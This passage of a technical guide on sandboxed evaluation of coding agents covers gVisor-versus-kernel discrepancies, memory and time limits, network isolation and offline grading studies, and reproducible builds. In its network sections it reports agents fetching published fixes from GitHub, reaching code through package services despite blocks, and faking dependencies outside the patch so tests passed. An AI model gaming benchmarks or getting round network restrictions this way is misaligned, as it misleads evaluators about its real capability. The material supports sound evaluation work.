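In each environment, 870 cases pass, but 60 cases have different results. The 30 that fail only in the sandbox are possible false failures. The 30 that pass only in the sandbox are possible false passes, and they make up 3.4 percent of the cases that passed there. A sandbox that matched the ordinary kernel on every case would have the same totals. The report should therefore give the number of cases that pass in both environments, fail in both, pass only in the sandbox, and pass only on the ordinary kernel. It should also list the cases that differ and count separately any case with mixed results within either environment.

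Tencent's published figures contain only the totals. The engineers also describe a filter that keeps only the cases that fail under gVisor alone, which suits their goal of replacing ordinary containers without losing correct results. Someone about to release an agent's work has more reason to examine cases that pass in the sandbox and fail on an ordinary kernel. Tan and colleagues do not explain why four collections did better under gVisor. In two of them, SWE-Gym and SWE-bench Pro, the surplus was the same before and after the fixes.

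The sandbox in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the host's kernel and gives each task a private directory and a set of Python packages instead of a container. The researchers had two models write patches for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then scored the same patches in the official container and in their sandbox. No patch passed only in the container, but 7 of the smaller model's patches and 11 of the larger model's passed only in the sandbox.

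If differences were equally likely in both directions, all 11 would point the same way only about once in a thousand times. Network restrictions, package versions or hard-to-trace faults kept some tests from running properly in the sandbox. Yuan and colleagues removed some of these tests, and on nine tasks they ignored the failures and counted the task as passed, which explains the pattern. They attribute every disagreement to such known limitations and judge the two evaluations consistent.

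That is fair for average scores, which rose by only 1.4 percentage points for the smaller model. But 7 of that model's 74 sandbox passes, nearly one in ten, failed in the official container. Removing a troublesome test prevents false failures, but it can also let bad work pass.

### What the 13 percent of native failures mean

On ordinary Linux, 13.2 percent of Tencent's cases failed, about 9,800 in all. Anyone who tested only in gVisor before the fixes would have seen about 11,000 failures and couldn't have told which ones the sandbox caused. Attributing them all to the sandbox would have overstated its net effect about ninefold. If the solutions were the known correct ones, it would have been just as wrong to attribute the failures to errors in the solutions.

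The 13 percent rate does not carry over to other sets of tasks. More than half of the failures came from Multi-SWE-RL, and Tan and colleagues attribute those to their own evaluation software, which they were still adapting. Without that collection, the rate is 7 percent. It was below 1 percent on SWE-smith and zero on SWE-bench Verified. Each set of tasks needs its own measurement, made by running known correct solutions on an ordinary kernel before any agent attempts the tasks. A private project has no such solutions for new work, so the nearest substitute is to run the existing test suite on the code before the agent changes it.

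Failure in both environments also does not prove that the work is wrong, because a paired run cannot reveal the effects of conditions that the two environments share. Ding and colleagues found two tasks in SWE-bench Pro whose reference patches failed in every set-up they compared. All of these runs logged network errors, so the lack of a network may have caused the failures.

### When both sides pass by different routes

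On Intel and AMD processors, gVisor fully or partly implements 274 of 350 Linux system calls, according to its developers' table. The other 76 cause fewer failures than one might expect. gVisor's compatibility guide, *Applications*, explains that most of them are alternatives to calls gVisor supports. Many language libraries try a newer call first and switch to an older one if the newer one is unavailable.

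This keeps programs running, but a test under gVisor may run different code than the target system would. One version of the Go programming language's standard library uses copy_file_range only if the kernel reports version 5.3 or later. In a September 2026 demonstration on gVisor's blog, gVisor reported version 4.19.0. A Go program with that library would therefore skip the call under gVisor, even after Tencent's repair, and copy the file another way.

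The difference can matter because the real call has had bugs. Linux man-pages' *copy_file_range(2)* records that on Linux 5.3 to 5.18, the call could fail to copy a file on some virtual file systems and still report success. A program that checks the kernel version but has no other safeguard could copy correctly in the sandbox and lose data on one of those kernels. A paired run would catch this only if the ordinary side used an affected kernel and file system and a test compared the copied contents.

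gVisor's developers use paired runs themselves, at the level of single system calls. Each file in gVisor's system-call test suite produces one version that runs directly on Linux and others that run inside gVisor. Developers are advised to write the test first and make sure it passes on Linux, because the manual pages sometimes contain errors. Releases also go through the regression tests of Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go.

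gVisor publishes a list of tested applications as well, which rates the coding agent Claude Code and the database PostgreSQL as compatible and running Docker inside the sandbox as partly so. The list is a best effort without guarantees, and an agent that runs well under gVisor may be working on a project that does not. The guide's own advice is that "the only real way to know if it will work is to try".

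MicroVMs need such tests too, although they run a real Linux kernel. *SideKernel* compares five microVM sandboxes for Mac computers, one of them built by the author. In all five, a program watching a shared file from inside the sandbox received no notice when the tester edited the file on the host. In two, file permissions also failed to carry over between host and sandbox. An agent building a tool that reacts to edited files might conclude that correct code was broken, although both kernels were working normally and the notice was lost between them.

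### The order of diagnosis

When a container works under runc but fails under runsc, gVisor's troubleshooting page names a compatibility problem or a missing feature as the most likely cause. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, ended up reclassifying many such failures as faults in the tests. The two accounts may describe different situations. A program that never starts under gVisor probably needs something gVisor lacks, while one failed test in a large suite has many other possible explanations. The order of checks that Tan and colleagues recommend works for both:

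1. Run the same command in a plain container, repeatedly and from a fresh copy each time.
2. If it fails there too, even occasionally, look first at the test, the configuration and possible races.
3. If it fails only in the sandbox, look for something missing. Typical signs are the error "function not implemented" and a missing file under /proc or /sys, where Linux publishes information about the system.
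4. If nothing is missing, compare the logs and the system calls on both sides. The tool strace records each call and its result. This helps to separate a call that behaves wrongly from a race or a difference in configuration.
5. Only then search gVisor's code for the fault. Reduce the failure to the smallest program that shows it, repair it, keep that program as a permanent test and rerun the original case.

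Work that passes in the sandbox but fails on an ordinary kernel deserves the same treatment, with the two environments swapped. The work may be at fault, and the sandbox may allow something that the kernel rejects.

A plain container only approximates the target system. It uses the kernel of whatever machine it runs on, so the same image can behave differently on two hosts. Go 1.15 began using the copy_file_range system call, and a report on Go's issue tracker describes file operations failing in containers on hosts whose older kernels lacked it. In a paired run on a developer's up-to-date machine, the ordinary run would have passed and would not have revealed the failure on a server with an older kernel. The ordinary run should therefore use the target's kernel version and file system type wherever possible.

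## Setting processor, memory and time limits

Two sandboxes with the same kernel and task image can produce different test results if one has less memory, processor time or time to finish. Whoever runs the sandbox sets these limits, which affect both the tests and which solutions an agent can try.

### Guaranteed allocation and hard limit

A container usually has two settings for each resource. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the system reserves for it, and the hard limit is the most it may use. Kubernetes, a widely used program that runs containers across many machines, places a container only on a machine with enough unreserved capacity for its guaranteed allocation. The container may use more than this if the machine has spare capacity, up to the hard limit (Kubernetes, *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*).

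The kernel enforces the hard limit differently for processor time and for memory. It divides processor time into intervals, usually of 100 milliseconds. A container limited to a tenth of a core can run for 10 milliseconds in each interval and must then wait for the next, so its programs slow down but keep running. A program that runs out of memory can't simply wait, so when a container tries to exceed its memory limit, the kernel normally kills one of its processes (an out-of-memory kill).

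Coding agents are prone to such kills because they use memory in short bursts. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded memory use once a second during 144 runs of programming tasks. The agent program itself needed about 185 MB. Running tests and installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. The most extreme case was a task on a medical-imaging library, where memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, about 15 times the average. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found peaks of 2 to 4 times the average in other coding tasks, so a limit near the average would still kill the work.

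Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory, and the operator uses that figure for both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit. If a test needs 3 GB for one second, the kernel kills it, even if the machine has 100 GB free. With a guaranteed 2 GB and a hard limit of 6 GB, the test would probably finish. Operators can easily make the two settings equal by accident, because Kubernetes copies the limit to the guaranteed allocation when they specify only a limit.

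However, Kubernetes does not reserve the memory between the two settings. If several sandboxes on one machine need it at once, Kubernetes may remove one, so a run that depends on this memory can pass on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one. Linux also offers a soft limit, which slows a container down and reclaims memory instead of killing anything. Zheng and colleagues consider it a poor fit for agents, because the kernel cannot distinguish the agent program's own memory from that of a test it has started, and applies the limit to both.

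### Tests that fail more often with fewer resources

A shortage of computing resources can make a test less reliable even when nothing runs out completely. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the test suites of 52 Java, JavaScript and Python projects under 27 combinations of processor, memory, disk and network limits, 300 times each. The unrestricted set-up had four processor cores and 16 GiB of memory.

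They call a flaky test resource-affected if its failure rate under some restricted set-up differs significantly from its rate in the unrestricted one. The test must also pass at least once under that restriction, which excludes tests that cannot run there.

One example comes from a Java library that runs JavaScript code in a small sandbox of its own. The test failed in 2 of 300 runs with full resources. It failed in 80 of 300 with a tenth of a core, and in 18 of 300 with four cores but only 0.5 GiB of memory. To decide whether such a difference could be chance, Silva and colleagues used Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the restriction made no difference. With 82 failures in 600 runs, one would expect 41 failures and 259 passes on each side. Both sides are off by 39, so the statistic is

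2 × 39²/41 + 2 × 39²/259 ≈ 85.9

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Because the researchers made many comparisons, some would pass that threshold by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold to limit the expected share of significant results that are false.

By this standard, 283 of the 608 flaky tests they found, or 46.5 percent, were resource-affected. The share in everyday testing would be different, because only 86 of the 608 were flaky in the 300 unrestricted runs. The others appeared in thousands of further runs, most of them under restrictions.

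Processor limits alone affected 109 tests, memory limits alone affected 64, and network limits alone affected one. Of the tests affected by memory limits, 52 came from one Python project, setuptools. Memory may matter more than these counts suggest, because several other projects couldn't run their tests with 0.5 GiB of memory.

More resources do not always make a test more reliable. One test in the Java-WebSocket project checks that a connection is in the middle of closing. It failed 14 times in 300 runs with full resources, as few as 4 times with somewhat fewer, and up to 69 times with the fewest. The test fails if the connection is still open at the time of the check, as happens on a slow machine, or has already closed, as happens on a fast one. A test like this could pass in a sandbox with moderate resources and fail on a faster target system.

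### How limits change an agent's results

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes what led the company's engineers to measure the 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of container errors. Their Kubernetes cluster used each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, while the leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

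In February 2026 the engineers reported running the benchmark in six configurations, ranging from the strict limit to no limit. The Claude model, agent software and tasks stayed the same.

| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
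| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the specification mainly stopped containers from being killed over brief spikes in resource use. The score barely moved, because most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, though some that crashed would probably have succeeded. Of the total rise of 6 points, almost 4 came between the threefold limit and no limit. The other 2 or so came from the earlier increases, and are too few to distinguish from noise.

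Above three times the specification, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a pass, more than 2 points of that rise must have come from runs that would not have crashed under the tighter limit. Anthropic attributes this to the extra memory, which let agents use approaches that need it, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

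In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

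A limit is too low if it kills sound work over a momentary spike in memory or processor use. But a limit that rules out a resource-heavy approach may be appropriate if the agent will work under similar limits in practice, because an agent that always installs large packages would fail on a small server.

Memory also matters more for some tasks than for others. Anthropic tested 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each and found that scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory, since these tasks need less of it.

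The effect of resource limits also depends on the model. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its memory and time limits. Removing the limits raised scores by 5.6 points on average, but by only 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 11.9 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored 6 points below the related GPT-5.2-codex with the limits and about 1 point above it without them. Because the study removed both limits at once, its results do not separate the effect of memory from that of time. Time probably accounts for much of the gain, since most of it came from a handful of tasks that had repeatedly timed out.

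### Time limits

An agent can face time limits on each command, on the whole task and on the grading. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild programs from scratch, any command that takes longer than three minutes ends with an error message, but the agent can run longer jobs in the background and check on them later. It receives a warning when ten minutes remain for the task. Without a warning, an agent may run out of time with a nearly finished solution that does not compile.

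Time limits on whole tasks have a large effect on Terminal-Bench results. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found that more than half of the failed runs had ended at the time limit. The share was 18 percent for agents using Google's Gemini CLI and 68 percent for those using Claude Code.

The researchers then allowed up to 32 times the standard time. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic agent program. The longer limit closed most of that gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it reduced a 30-point gap to 5. So Codex's advantage was mainly speed, not the ability to solve many more tasks. Most of the tasks still unsolved at 32 times the limit failed for reasons other than time.

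A time limit also counts the time an agent spends waiting, so two runs with the same limit can leave an agent with different amounts of working time. Gupta and colleagues found that slow responses from the model's servers and retries after errors used up time that agents needed for the task. Running several tasks on one machine made this worse, because the tasks shared a network connection and downloaded their packages more slowly. Slower system calls under gVisor would have a similar effect. Anthropic's engineers noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers were busier at some hours.

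Individual tests also have time limits. Berndt, Baltes and Bach (2024), in *Taming Timeout Flakiness*, repeatedly ran more than 700 of SAP HANA's tests on unchanged code and traced 70 percent of flaky failures to timeouts. The later SAP study described above sorted repair reports and attributed only 16 percent of them to timeouts. The first study counted failures and the second counted reports, so a test that times out a hundred times adds a hundred failures to the first count but may add only one report to the second.

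SAP's developers had usually responded to flaky timeouts by raising limits by hand or splitting up long tests. Berndt and colleagues instead calculated each limit from the test's recorded running times, weighing the harm of a false timeout against the time lost waiting for a test that has hung. In their data, this reduced flaky timeouts by 80 percent and lowered the median limit by 25 percent. It could do both because some limits had been too tight and others much too loose.

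### Why regrading is less sensitive than rerunning the agent

When a grader reruns the tests on a finished patch, a slower processor can change the verdict only if a test depends on timing or the whole run exceeds its time limit. When Ding and colleagues regraded 1,929 archived evaluations, cutting the processor allowance from four cores to a quarter of a core changed only 2 majority verdicts.

Processor and time limits can also change what the agent does when it is rerun, rather than only having its patch regraded. Suppose a model needs 6 minutes to write its responses for a task, and the agent runs a test suite six times, at one minute per run on a full core. The task takes 12 minutes. On a quarter of a core, each test run takes 4 minutes and the task takes 30, so with a 15-minute limit the agent runs out of time. Regrading its completed patch on the same quarter of a core would take only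 4 minutes and give the usual verdict. If a slow test hits the time limit for a single command, the agent may also conclude that its code hangs and start rewriting something that works.

Stable regrading is therefore no evidence that the agent would produce the same patch under other limits. Too little memory can also kill the tests during regrading, as it did on the four JavaScript tasks that Ding and colleagues could not fully grade.

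Tests of speed are another exception. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran known correct patches on four machines. The patches came from three benchmarks that ask agents to make programs faster. In one benchmark, SWE-Perf, many of the patches barely changed the running time, so small differences between machines could decide whether a patch counts as an improvement. In another, one task's patch could not be scored because of a processor instruction that not every machine supports.

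### Choosing and reporting limits

The same limits rarely suit both the agent and the target system. An agent may need 8 GB of memory to compile a program that will later run in 512 MB. It makes sense to set limits for the agent's work first, then separate ones for the final check.

1. Measure what the task needs. Run a known correct solution and its tests several times with ample resources, and record the peak memory and the running time. Buchanan and colleagues set Terminal-Bench's revised limits to at least 1.5 times these needs, after finding that some original limits were too tight even for the reference solution. An agent that explores and repeats tests may need more.
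2. Set the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately. Anthropic recommends a gap wide enough to prevent most accidental kills but narrow enough that scores at the two ends agree within noise. A hard limit of three times the specification achieved this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other tasks need their own measurement.
3. Base time limits on the slower measured runs, and record how long the agent spent waiting for the model. Keep the number of sandboxes per machine constant.
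4. Run the final check with the target's limits. If the server kills a program that exceeds 512 MB, the sandbox should do the same, or it may produce a false pass. An agent that will itself work on the target needs the target's limits throughout its work.
5. Repeat the check with less than the target provides, for instance half the processor time. This can expose timing faults and shows how much margin the work has when the server is busy. Silva and colleagues recommend it as a cheap way to find flaky tests, provided that the suite still has enough memory to finish. A failure at this level is a reason to investigate, not to reject the work. Running the old code under the same limits helps show whether the fault is new. If the target is faster than the sandbox, run the check with more resources too.

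A report of the results should state both settings for each resource, all the time limits, the processor model, the sandbox provider and the number of sandboxes per machine. Published scores sometimes come from different settings. Official Terminal-Bench 2.0 submissions must keep each task's own limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports results from Terminal-Bench containers that were each allowed up to 16 GB of memory and six hours.

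The report should also explain how it counts runs that ended early. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs that the infrastructure cancelled, but scores those in which the agent caused an out-of-memory kill. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, whatever the cause. If 60 of 100 runs pass, 34 fail and 6 end because of infrastructure faults, the pass rate is 64 percent under the *Accelerate Bench* rule and 60 percent under Gupta and colleagues' rule. Giving all three counts lets readers calculate either figure. The log should also include the kernel's record of memory kills, because exit code 137, the usual sign of an out-of-memory kill, shows only that something forcibly stopped the process.

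## Cutting off the network and fixing the dependencies

Whoever runs a sandbox decides what it can reach over the network. If the network is open, the packages and web pages that a test uses can change over time, and the agent may find a published solution instead of working one out. But if the network is closed, correct work can fail because it needs something that only the network provides. Whoever runs the sandbox makes this decision twice for each task, once for the agent's work and once for the grader's tests, and can choose differently each time.

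### What goes wrong with an open network

Developers usually build a task image from a Dockerfile, a list of installation commands. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026), a literature review, found that the most commonly documented reason a Dockerfile stops working or produces a different image is a change outside the Dockerfile, such as a new library version. Such changes can also affect a test that downloads packages as it runs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) names nine benchmark tasks that needed repair because their dependencies no longer matched what the original build required.

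Network access also lets agents look up published solutions, because most coding benchmarks take their tasks from public projects and the real fix is usually online. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) audited 439 runs in which agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had network access, and found that 312 had fetched the original fix. Those runs passed 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for runs that never used the network. This gap is only a rough measure of the benefit of copying, because the agents chose when to look something up and may have done so on different kinds of tasks. Agents using Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs.

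Running the same tasks with and without network access gives better evidence. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The paper also cites a separate revision of the benchmark, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. The 15 give a rough idea of how many verdicts change by chance.

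When Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Because Cursor made both changes, the network accounts for only part of the drop. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), four of five agent configurations retrieved the original source code when they could, and all four scored higher with the network open.

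A copied fix may still work on the target system, so its origin matters little to someone who only needs that one patch. But the origin is very important when judging the agent, because a new fault in a company's private code has no published fix to copy. In tests of hacking skills, an agent with unintended internet access may also reach other people's systems.

### What goes wrong with a closed network

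Some tests need the network by design. Ding and colleagues found 23 archived verdicts that every rerun contradicted. Nine of them came from two Sphinx tasks whose required tests fetch a web address. The archived runs had network access and the reruns did not, so no patch could have passed those tests in the reruns.

A closed network can also make the agent's working conditions unrealistic. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents that write software documentation, blocks the internet even though its developers consider access valuable in ordinary use. In an earlier version, 31 percent of runs had retrieved the change the task was made from. Another 6 percent had copied from other agents' earlier work on a shared machine, which blocking the internet would not have prevented.

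In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents were supposed to be able to install packages but not to find the test problems, which were in a public database. Full isolation would have prevented the installs as well as the lookups. The agents instead ran with their web-search tool switched off and instructions not to use the internet. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, and the paper acknowledges that a block in the sandbox itself would be more robust. *What Does a Harness Buy?* records a move from an instruction to such a block.

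### The arrangements in use

Operators have settled on several compromises between these two problems.

| Arrangement | What can change through the network | Where a published fix could still come from | Correct work that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | Packages, web pages, services | Anywhere online | Work that needs a service that is down or has changed |
| Code-hosting sites blocked | Packages and all unblocked pages | Package services and other sites | Work that needs code from a blocked site |
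| Dependencies in the image, network off | Nothing until someone rebuilds the image | Files left in the image, such as later project history | Work that needs a package or version missing from the image |
| Cache built from the reference patch, network off | Nothing until someone rebuilds the cache | Files left in the image or the cache | Work that needs versions the reference patch does not use |

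Blocking code-hosting sites is the smallest change. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety blocks five GitHub addresses when a container starts and hides the project's history until grading, but warns that more capable models may find other ways around the test. Huang and colleagues saw this on DeepSeek's platform, where agents obtained published code through package services and installed newer releases that already contained the feature they were supposed to write. The platform can therefore change which services a task may use from one stage to the next.

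If the image already contains the dependencies, the tests don't need to download them. *SWE-rebench V2* takes this approach for 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, and its images take up about 26 TiB. For each project, an AI agent works out the installation commands once, using the most recent task, and the pipeline reuses them for the other tasks. The images still need maintenance, because outside packages and other online resources can change or disappear. They also don't cover software that needs several services or an external database. Some task descriptions link to web pages that an agent may not be able to open, so the developers label those tasks to let users exclude them.

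*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) has an AI agent decide what belongs in the image, which the agent builds with the network on for tests that will run with it off. The agent receives a list of things that redoing the task might require and must state whether it installed each one, found it already there, judged it unnecessary, could not get it or could not tell. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* set-up also installs the dependencies in advance, allows no network access and deletes the project history that came after the reported problem. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, puts the test dependencies into the image and leaves the network restrictions to a separate program that the agent cannot modify.

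The second version of SWE-bench Pro, which has 642 tasks, restricts network access while the agent works. The sandbox can reach only the server that runs the model, so the agent can no longer look for a solution online. The network is open during setup, and it opens again for grading because 32 tasks download something at that stage. The verdicts on those 32 tasks therefore still depend on outside services.

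The grader also applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the task image, so the agent's other changes to its sandbox are lost. Dan and colleagues found a few cases in which agents could not download a dependency and made an imitation of it outside the patch. Their patches passed in the agents' sandboxes but failed in the fresh copy. The grader also rightly fails honest work that relies on a package the agent installed but never declared.

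### A test of offline grading

The grader for the first version of SWE-bench Pro has an option that only switches off the network. In October 2026, Ding and colleagues reported a test of how often turning the network off makes the grader reject patches it had previously accepted. They set their rules before collecting the data and tested whether the grader rejected at least 3 percent of these patches. They predicted that the study would not show a rate that high.

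The option matters most for projects written in the programming language Go. A Go project lists the modules (versioned packages of code) it needs, and Go's tools download any missing ones when they build the project. The networked grader allowed these downloads.

Ding and colleagues took 120 tasks and, for each, up to four accepted patches from published agent runs. They added the reference patch, an empty patch that changes nothing and, where one was available, a patch that the official grader had rejected. Each ran three times in each of three set-ups, or arms:

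- The baseline arm imitates the networked grader. The container has no connection, but a local store supplies the modules that the patch requests. The researchers downloaded these beforehand and checked them against the project's recorded checksums.
- The restricted arm uses the offline option, with only the modules already in the task image.
- The restored arm adds the modules that this particular patch requested in the baseline. It leaves out other versions of the project under repair, since a later one might contain the fix.

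A patch counted as a confirmed loss only if it passed all three baseline runs, failed all three restricted runs and passed all three restored runs. The restricted logs also had to contain a network error, such as a failure to look up a server's address. Repeating the runs guards against flaky tests, and a patch that passes again in the restored runs shows that the missing modules caused the failure. A task counted only if its reference patch passed and its empty patch failed in all three restricted runs.

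Of the 120 tasks, 113 met this last condition. One of the other seven, from the security scanner Vuls, shows the most obvious harm of offline grading. Its reference patch passed every baseline and restored run but failed every restricted run because Go could not download the modules.

Of the 312 accepted patches in the sample, 281 could be evaluated, and none was lost. But 222 of those were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, where the baseline arm added nothing and all three arms were identical. Running a patch three times in the same set-up can reveal a flaky test, but not an effect of the network. The offline option changed the configuration for only 59 patches, all in Go and from 25 tasks.

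Zero losses among 59 patches are consistent with a true loss rate of up to 4.95 percent, at 95 percent confidence and if the patches are independent (a later section gives the formula). The study therefore could not rule out the 3 percent rate it set out to test. Ruling it out would have taken 99 independent Go patches without a loss. Patches for the same task often resemble each other, so counting by task is more cautious, and it raises the limit to 11.29 percent of tasks. Another 13 Go patches dropped out before the analysis, and if all of them had been losses, the limit per patch would be 27 percent. This is a worst case, but the imitation network may well have been unable to serve patches that need unusual modules.

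The zero also applies only to tasks whose reference patch still passes when graded offline. An operator who switched off the network without checking this would have kept the Vuls task, where even the known correct solution fails.

Ding and colleagues tried to resolve this question with the follow-up experiment described earlier, which tested the remaining 63 Go tasks and was inconclusive. They used a stricter rule that counted a single failed restricted run as a rejection. They excluded four tasks because the reference patches failed with the offline option. On two of the other 59, an accepted patch failed one of three restricted runs.

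Both failures came from a crash in the code of Teleport, a remote-access program. The same crash had occurred with the reference patch in a baseline run that had all the modules it needed, so missing modules cannot be the only cause. Nobody has measured whether working offline makes the crash more frequent. The experiment therefore neither supports the earlier zero nor shows that offline grading rejected a correct patch.

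### A cache built from one solution

When the reference patch fails in a closed environment, the obvious fix is to store whatever the patch needs. The LEGO-RL software does this for Go tasks. It applies the reference patch, reads the resulting list of modules, downloads those versions and caches them for grading with the network off.

Ding and colleagues reconstructed such caches for 11 tasks, which they chose because the reference patch changes the project's Go modules. With the network off, the reference patch failed on 8 tasks without the cache and passed on all 11 with it. That result would normally be enough to validate the caches. Deng and colleagues, for instance, had validated the original SWE-bench Pro images by running the tests on the reference solution several times.

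The researchers then graded 15 patches agents had written for seven of these tasks. The official grader had accepted all 15, and all had passed in the baseline arm. Six failed every run with the cache. On one task, from the feature-switching program Flipt, patches by three models each added the semver library, in version 3.1.1 or 1.5.0. The reference patch used neither version, so neither was in the cache, and Go could not download them. All six patches passed every run once the researchers supplied the modules each one needed.

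The grader gave these six patches the same verdict as a wrong fix, even though the library version a patch uses is no evidence of whether it fixes the problem. In training, such verdicts would teach a model to avoid dependencies that the reference solution does not use. More reruns would not help, because the grader misjudges the same solutions every time. With the network off and no cache, an operator would probably notice the problem, since the reference patch usually failed too. The cache removes this warning sign without fixing the problem for other solutions.

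The failure rate of six out of 15 (40 percent) doesn't estimate how often such errors occur, because Ding and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that were likely to show the fault, and all six failures came from three of them. In the 120-task sample, only one reference patch changed a Go module, and the follow-up added four. The cache caused no rejections among the accepted patches for those five tasks. How common the fault is may depend on how often solutions add a package. Even one such failure is enough to prove that a passing reference patch does not validate a cache.

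### Whether wrong patches still fail

Supplying each patch with its own modules corrected the six false failures. But a change that lets more patches pass could also let bad ones through, so Ding and colleagues had decided in advance that the change would count as safe only if no patch that failed in both other arms passed any restored run.

The study did not meet this criterion. One Python patch that the official grader had rejected passed a single restored run after failing all its other runs. Extra modules did not cause this, because the restored arm adds none for Python. The most likely cause is a flaky test, though the researchers did not trace it. They counted the case as their rule required.

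The officially rejected patches were also an imperfect standard. Of the 112 in the main study, 9 passed every run in every arm, so their original rejection may have had more to do with the first run's environment than with the patches themselves. No rejected patch visibly used the added modules, but for five tasks the logs would not have shown it. It is still unclear whether this way of supplying modules prevents wrong patches from passing.

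### Validating a closed environment

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Set network access separately for the agent's work and for grading. Enforce it in the sandbox and not only in the instructions, and tell the agent what it cannot reach.
2. Build the image with the network on, record the exact version of every package, and then run the tests with the network off.
3. Test the closed environment on several correct solutions. At least one should use packages or versions that the reference patch does not. Patches that an earlier grader accepted are a cheap source, because they cost computing time but no new human judgement. A private project can use past changes that added or upgraded a package, each applied to the code as it stood at the time.
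4. Run each solution several times with its dependencies available and several times in the closed environment. If it fails only in the closed one, and the log shows a failed download, treat the environment as the suspect and not the patch.
5. When a patch declares a package that the image lacks, download exactly that version after the agent has finished. Check it against a published checksum, exclude later versions of the project itself, and then grade with the network off.
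6. Check that wrong solutions still fail. An empty patch is the minimum. Better examples are patches with a known fault, including one that adds a package, since an empty patch never touches the new dependencies. Repeat these runs too, because one flaky pass can look like a hole in the grader.
7. Count only the patches whose environment the new policy actually changes. A thousand Python patches reveal nothing about a rule that affects only Go downloads.

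The versions in the image must also match those on the target system. Suppose the image has version 2.1 of a date library, while the company's server installs the newest version at each release and now has 2.4. If version 2.4 handles a missing time zone differently, the patch can pass every offline run and still fail on the server. Installing the recorded versions on the server would prevent this. Alternatively, the final check can use the versions the server will run.

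## Rebuilding the environment and comparing the output: what reproducible-build studies show

A record of exact versions is only useful if someone can recreate the same environment from it. One can test this by building the environment, or a program, a second time and comparing the results. Linux developers have done this systematically since about 2014, mainly for security. *Lila* (2026), which describes a monitoring tool, gives the aim as a verifiable link between source code and compiled output. If independent builders all produce the file that a project publishes, then probably nobody inserted anything into it during the build. The same methods can test the images agents work in.

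### How the check works

The tester builds the same source twice and compares the hashes of the two outputs. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a fixed-length number called a digest. Changing a single byte of the file gives an unrelated digest, so equal digests mean, for practical purposes, that the files are identical. A tester can also build once and compare the result with a copy that someone else published earlier.

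Different digests show only that two outputs differ, so most testers use diffoscope, a tool from the Reproducible Builds project, to find where. It unpacks both outputs, including nested archives, and compares each pair of files with a method suited to their format. It may trace the difference between two large packages to one line in a text file.

That line may still be far from the cause. *Automated Localization for Unreproducible Builds* (Ren and Xuan, 2018) describes a case in dietlibc, a small C library. Diffoscope pointed to one compiled file, but the fault was in a build script that passed a list of files to the next tool in no fixed order. Sorting the list fixed it. Building and comparing are easy to automate, but developers mostly had to find such causes by hand.

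### Changing the surroundings on purpose

Two builds run a minute apart on one machine share almost all their conditions, so a match between them is weak evidence of reproducibility. But nobody can test a build under every possible condition. *SoK* (Pohl, Novák and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on scripting languages such as Python and JavaScript, describes the usual compromise, "adversarial rebuilding". Testers deliberately change the conditions that have caused trouble before and check whether the output stays the same.

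Reproducible Builds' *Variations introduced when testing Debian packages* lists the differences between two test builds of a package for Debian, a Linux distribution. One build runs in a time zone 12 hours behind UTC and the other in a zone 14 hours ahead. The zones are 26 hours apart, so the local date always differs. The tests also set the two clocks 398 days apart and, on Intel and AMD machines, change the language from English to Estonian. The user name, home directory, command shell and default file permissions change too. The second machine's host name is "i-capture-the-hostname", which is easy to spot if it appears in the output.

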